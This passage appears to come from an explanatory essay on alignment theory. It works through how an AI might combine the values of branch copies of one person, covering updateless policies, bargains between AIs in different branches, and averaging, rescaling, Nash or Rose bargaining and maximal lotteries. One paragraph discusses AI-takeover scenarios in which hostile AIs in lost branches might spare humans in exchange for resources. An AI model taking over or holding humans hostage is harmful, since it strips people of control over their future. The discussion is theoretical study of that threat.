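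Suppose the designer finishes the AI's code at nine o'clock and a foundation reads it at eleven. If the lamp turns green, the foundation will pay for a forest project worth 10 points to Ada, but only if the code shows that the AI would hand over equipment worth 4 points to her after a red lamp. A policy of handing it over scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6, and a policy of refusing scores 0. An AI that decides after seeing the red lamp and counts only its own branch will refuse, because handing over the equipment loses 4 points and refusing loses none. The foundation can predict this from the code, so the Ada in the green branch never gets her project.

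The action in the red branch now appears in two terms of T, so scope matters again. The nine o'clock Ada has good reason to want an AI that keeps to the earlier policy, since most of her future, measured by branch weight, gains from it. The hospital Ada can fairly complain that the policy makes her worse off for the sake of somebody else's forest.

Under an updateless policy, the branch-relative goal also loses its main advantage. Deciding whether to hand over the equipment means comparing the forest Ada's 10 points with the hospital Ada's 4, which requires both weights and a common scale. If the hospital Ada's loss from giving up the equipment were more than 90 points on the forest Ada's scale, refusing would be the better policy.

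### Bargains between branches

Two AIs in different branches might also try to trade. If each Ada cares only about her own branch, the AIs have nothing to trade, because nothing that happens in the other branch can benefit her. Suppose instead that both Adas care about both branches, and that each AI can give up 1 point of its own Ada's values to produce 3 points for the other Ada.

If both do so, the hospital Ada gives up 0.1 × 1 and gains 0.9 × 3, so she comes out 2.6 points ahead. The forest Ada gives up 0.9 × 1 and gains 0.1 × 3, so she ends up 0.6 points behind and should refuse. Both come out ahead only if the AI in the green branch gives up between about 0.04 and 0.33 points for each point the other AI gives up. A copy with a low weight can join the bargain but has little to offer.

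Neither AI can send the other a message or punish it for cheating. Each must work out what the other will do, which is easier if they share code written before the split. An AI that was about to cheat could infer that the other would probably cheat too. That inference is weaker than it would be for identical programs in identical situations, because one AI has seen red and the other green.

Debates about AI takeover have raised a more ambitious bargain, in which people in branches where humanity keeps control would use some of their resources to benefit hostile AIs from other branches if those AIs spare the people in their own branches. The difficulty is again the weight of the branches. If the surviving branches have less than about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight of the lost ones, the survivors could offer everything they own and still not secure even one star for the people in the lost branches. Supporters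 reply that illnesses, storms and other accidents change so much within a few years that the ratio cannot be that small.

Part of this disagreement comes from the difference between ignorance and branching. Someone can think that humanity has an even chance of survival and that nearly all branches will turn out the same way, without knowing which way. The survivors would also have to work out which lost civilizations exist in some branch and which are merely plausible.

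### Four ways to combine the copies' values

A designer who still wants a pooled goal has to choose a method for combining the women's values. The table shows the choice between a garden and a library under four methods, first with the original scores and then with the hospital Ada's score for the library multiplied by a hundred.

| Method | She scores the library 20 | She scores the library 2,000 |
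|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Garden, 9.0 to 5.6 | Library, 203.6 to 9.0 |
| Rescaling, then averaging | Garden, 0.9 to 0.1 | Garden, 0.9 to 0.1 |
| Weighted Nash bargaining | Garden with probability 0.9 | Garden with probability 0.9 |
| Maximal lottery | Garden with probability 1 | Garden with probability 1 |

**Averaging** is the simplest method, and the first that Leake and Persson mention for combining the scoring rules in QACI. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives it strong theoretical support. He proved that if a group's choices follow the standard rules for decisions under uncertainty, and the group always accepts a change that benefits somebody and harms nobody, then it acts as if it maximized a weighted sum of its members' scores. But the theorem doesn't fix the units of those scores, so a low-weight copy with extreme values can still decide everything. The hospital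 Ada gets libraries everywhere once she scores them above 54. An Ada with a weight of one in a million would need a score of about six million. Some branch will contain such an Ada, so a designer who chooses averaging needs an upper limit on the scores.

**Rescaling** puts both women's preferences on a common scale by counting each one's worst option as 0 and her best as 1. The hospital Ada's strong feelings then make no difference, and with only two options the method amounts to a weighted vote. However, options nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the AI could also burn down the forest, which the forest Ada scores at −90 and the hospital Ada at 0. On the forest Ada's new scale, the garden is worth 1 and the library 0.94, so she now seems almost indifferent between them. The library wins by 0.946 to 0.9, although burning the forest was never a serious possibility. The method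 also gives each copy a reason to misreport, since she can help her favorite option win by rating all the others at 0.

**Bargaining** treats the women as negotiators. The mathematician John Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. With the branch weights as exponents, the quantity to maximize is

(F − f)^0.9 × (H − h)^0.1

F and H are the forest Ada's and the hospital Ada's average scores under a plan, and f and h are their scores if the negotiations fail. Suppose failure leaves each woman with the building she likes less, so f is 4 and h is 0. If the AI builds the garden with probability p, the gains are 6p and 20(1 − p), and the product is largest when p is 0.9. Replacing 20 by 2,000 multiplies the product by the same amount for every p, so the best plan stays the same. A copy with a weight of one tenth therefore gets the building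 she prefers with probability one tenth, however extreme her values are.

Threats can upset this. Suppose the hospital Ada could burn a forest worth 50 points to the other woman if they failed to agree. Then f falls from 4 to −46, and the best p falls from 0.9 to about 0.07. The hospital Ada gets her library 93 percent of the time without burning anything. Leake and Persson therefore mention an alternative called Rose bargaining, by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, which might make it harder for the scoring rules to threaten each other. Under Rose bargaining, giving one player the power to destroy the other's gains doesn't change what either gets, but the method still has trouble with some conditional threats.

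**The maximal lottery** is a voting method that Kosoy mentions as an option for PreDCA. In that proposal, the voters are the AI's hypotheses about the world, weighted in proportion to their prior probability, but a designer could give the votes to the copies of Ada instead. The method looks for a lottery over the options that no other lottery beats, on average, in a weighted vote. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (2025), which adapts the method to combine feedback from many users of an AI system, describes it as Condorcet-consistent, meaning that an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote wins outright. The Ada with nine tenths of the weight therefore always gets the garden.

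It enters only when majorities go round in a circle. Suppose three copies, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, rank a garden, a library and a clinic as follows:

- 0.40: garden, library, clinic
- 0.35: library, clinic, garden
- 0.25: clinic, garden, library

The garden beats the library by 0.65 to 0.35, the library beats the clinic by 0.75 to 0.25, and the clinic beats the garden by 0.60 to 0.40. Under the maximal lottery, the AI then builds the garden with probability 0.5, the library with 0.2 and the clinic with 0.3. How strongly a copy feels still has no effect on these probabilities. This protects the AI from a fanatical copy, but it does nothing for one who would suffer terribly from the winning option.

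Kosoy suggests voting on policies, which can reverse the result for Ada. Suppose the two Adas vote on whether the AI builds gardens in both branches, or a garden in the green branch and a library in the red one. If each cares only about her own branch, the forest Ada is indifferent, because she gets a garden either way. The hospital Ada's vote of 0.1 then decides, and the AI in the red branch builds her a library. If the forest Ada instead wants gardens in both branches, she outvotes the hospital Ada nine to one.
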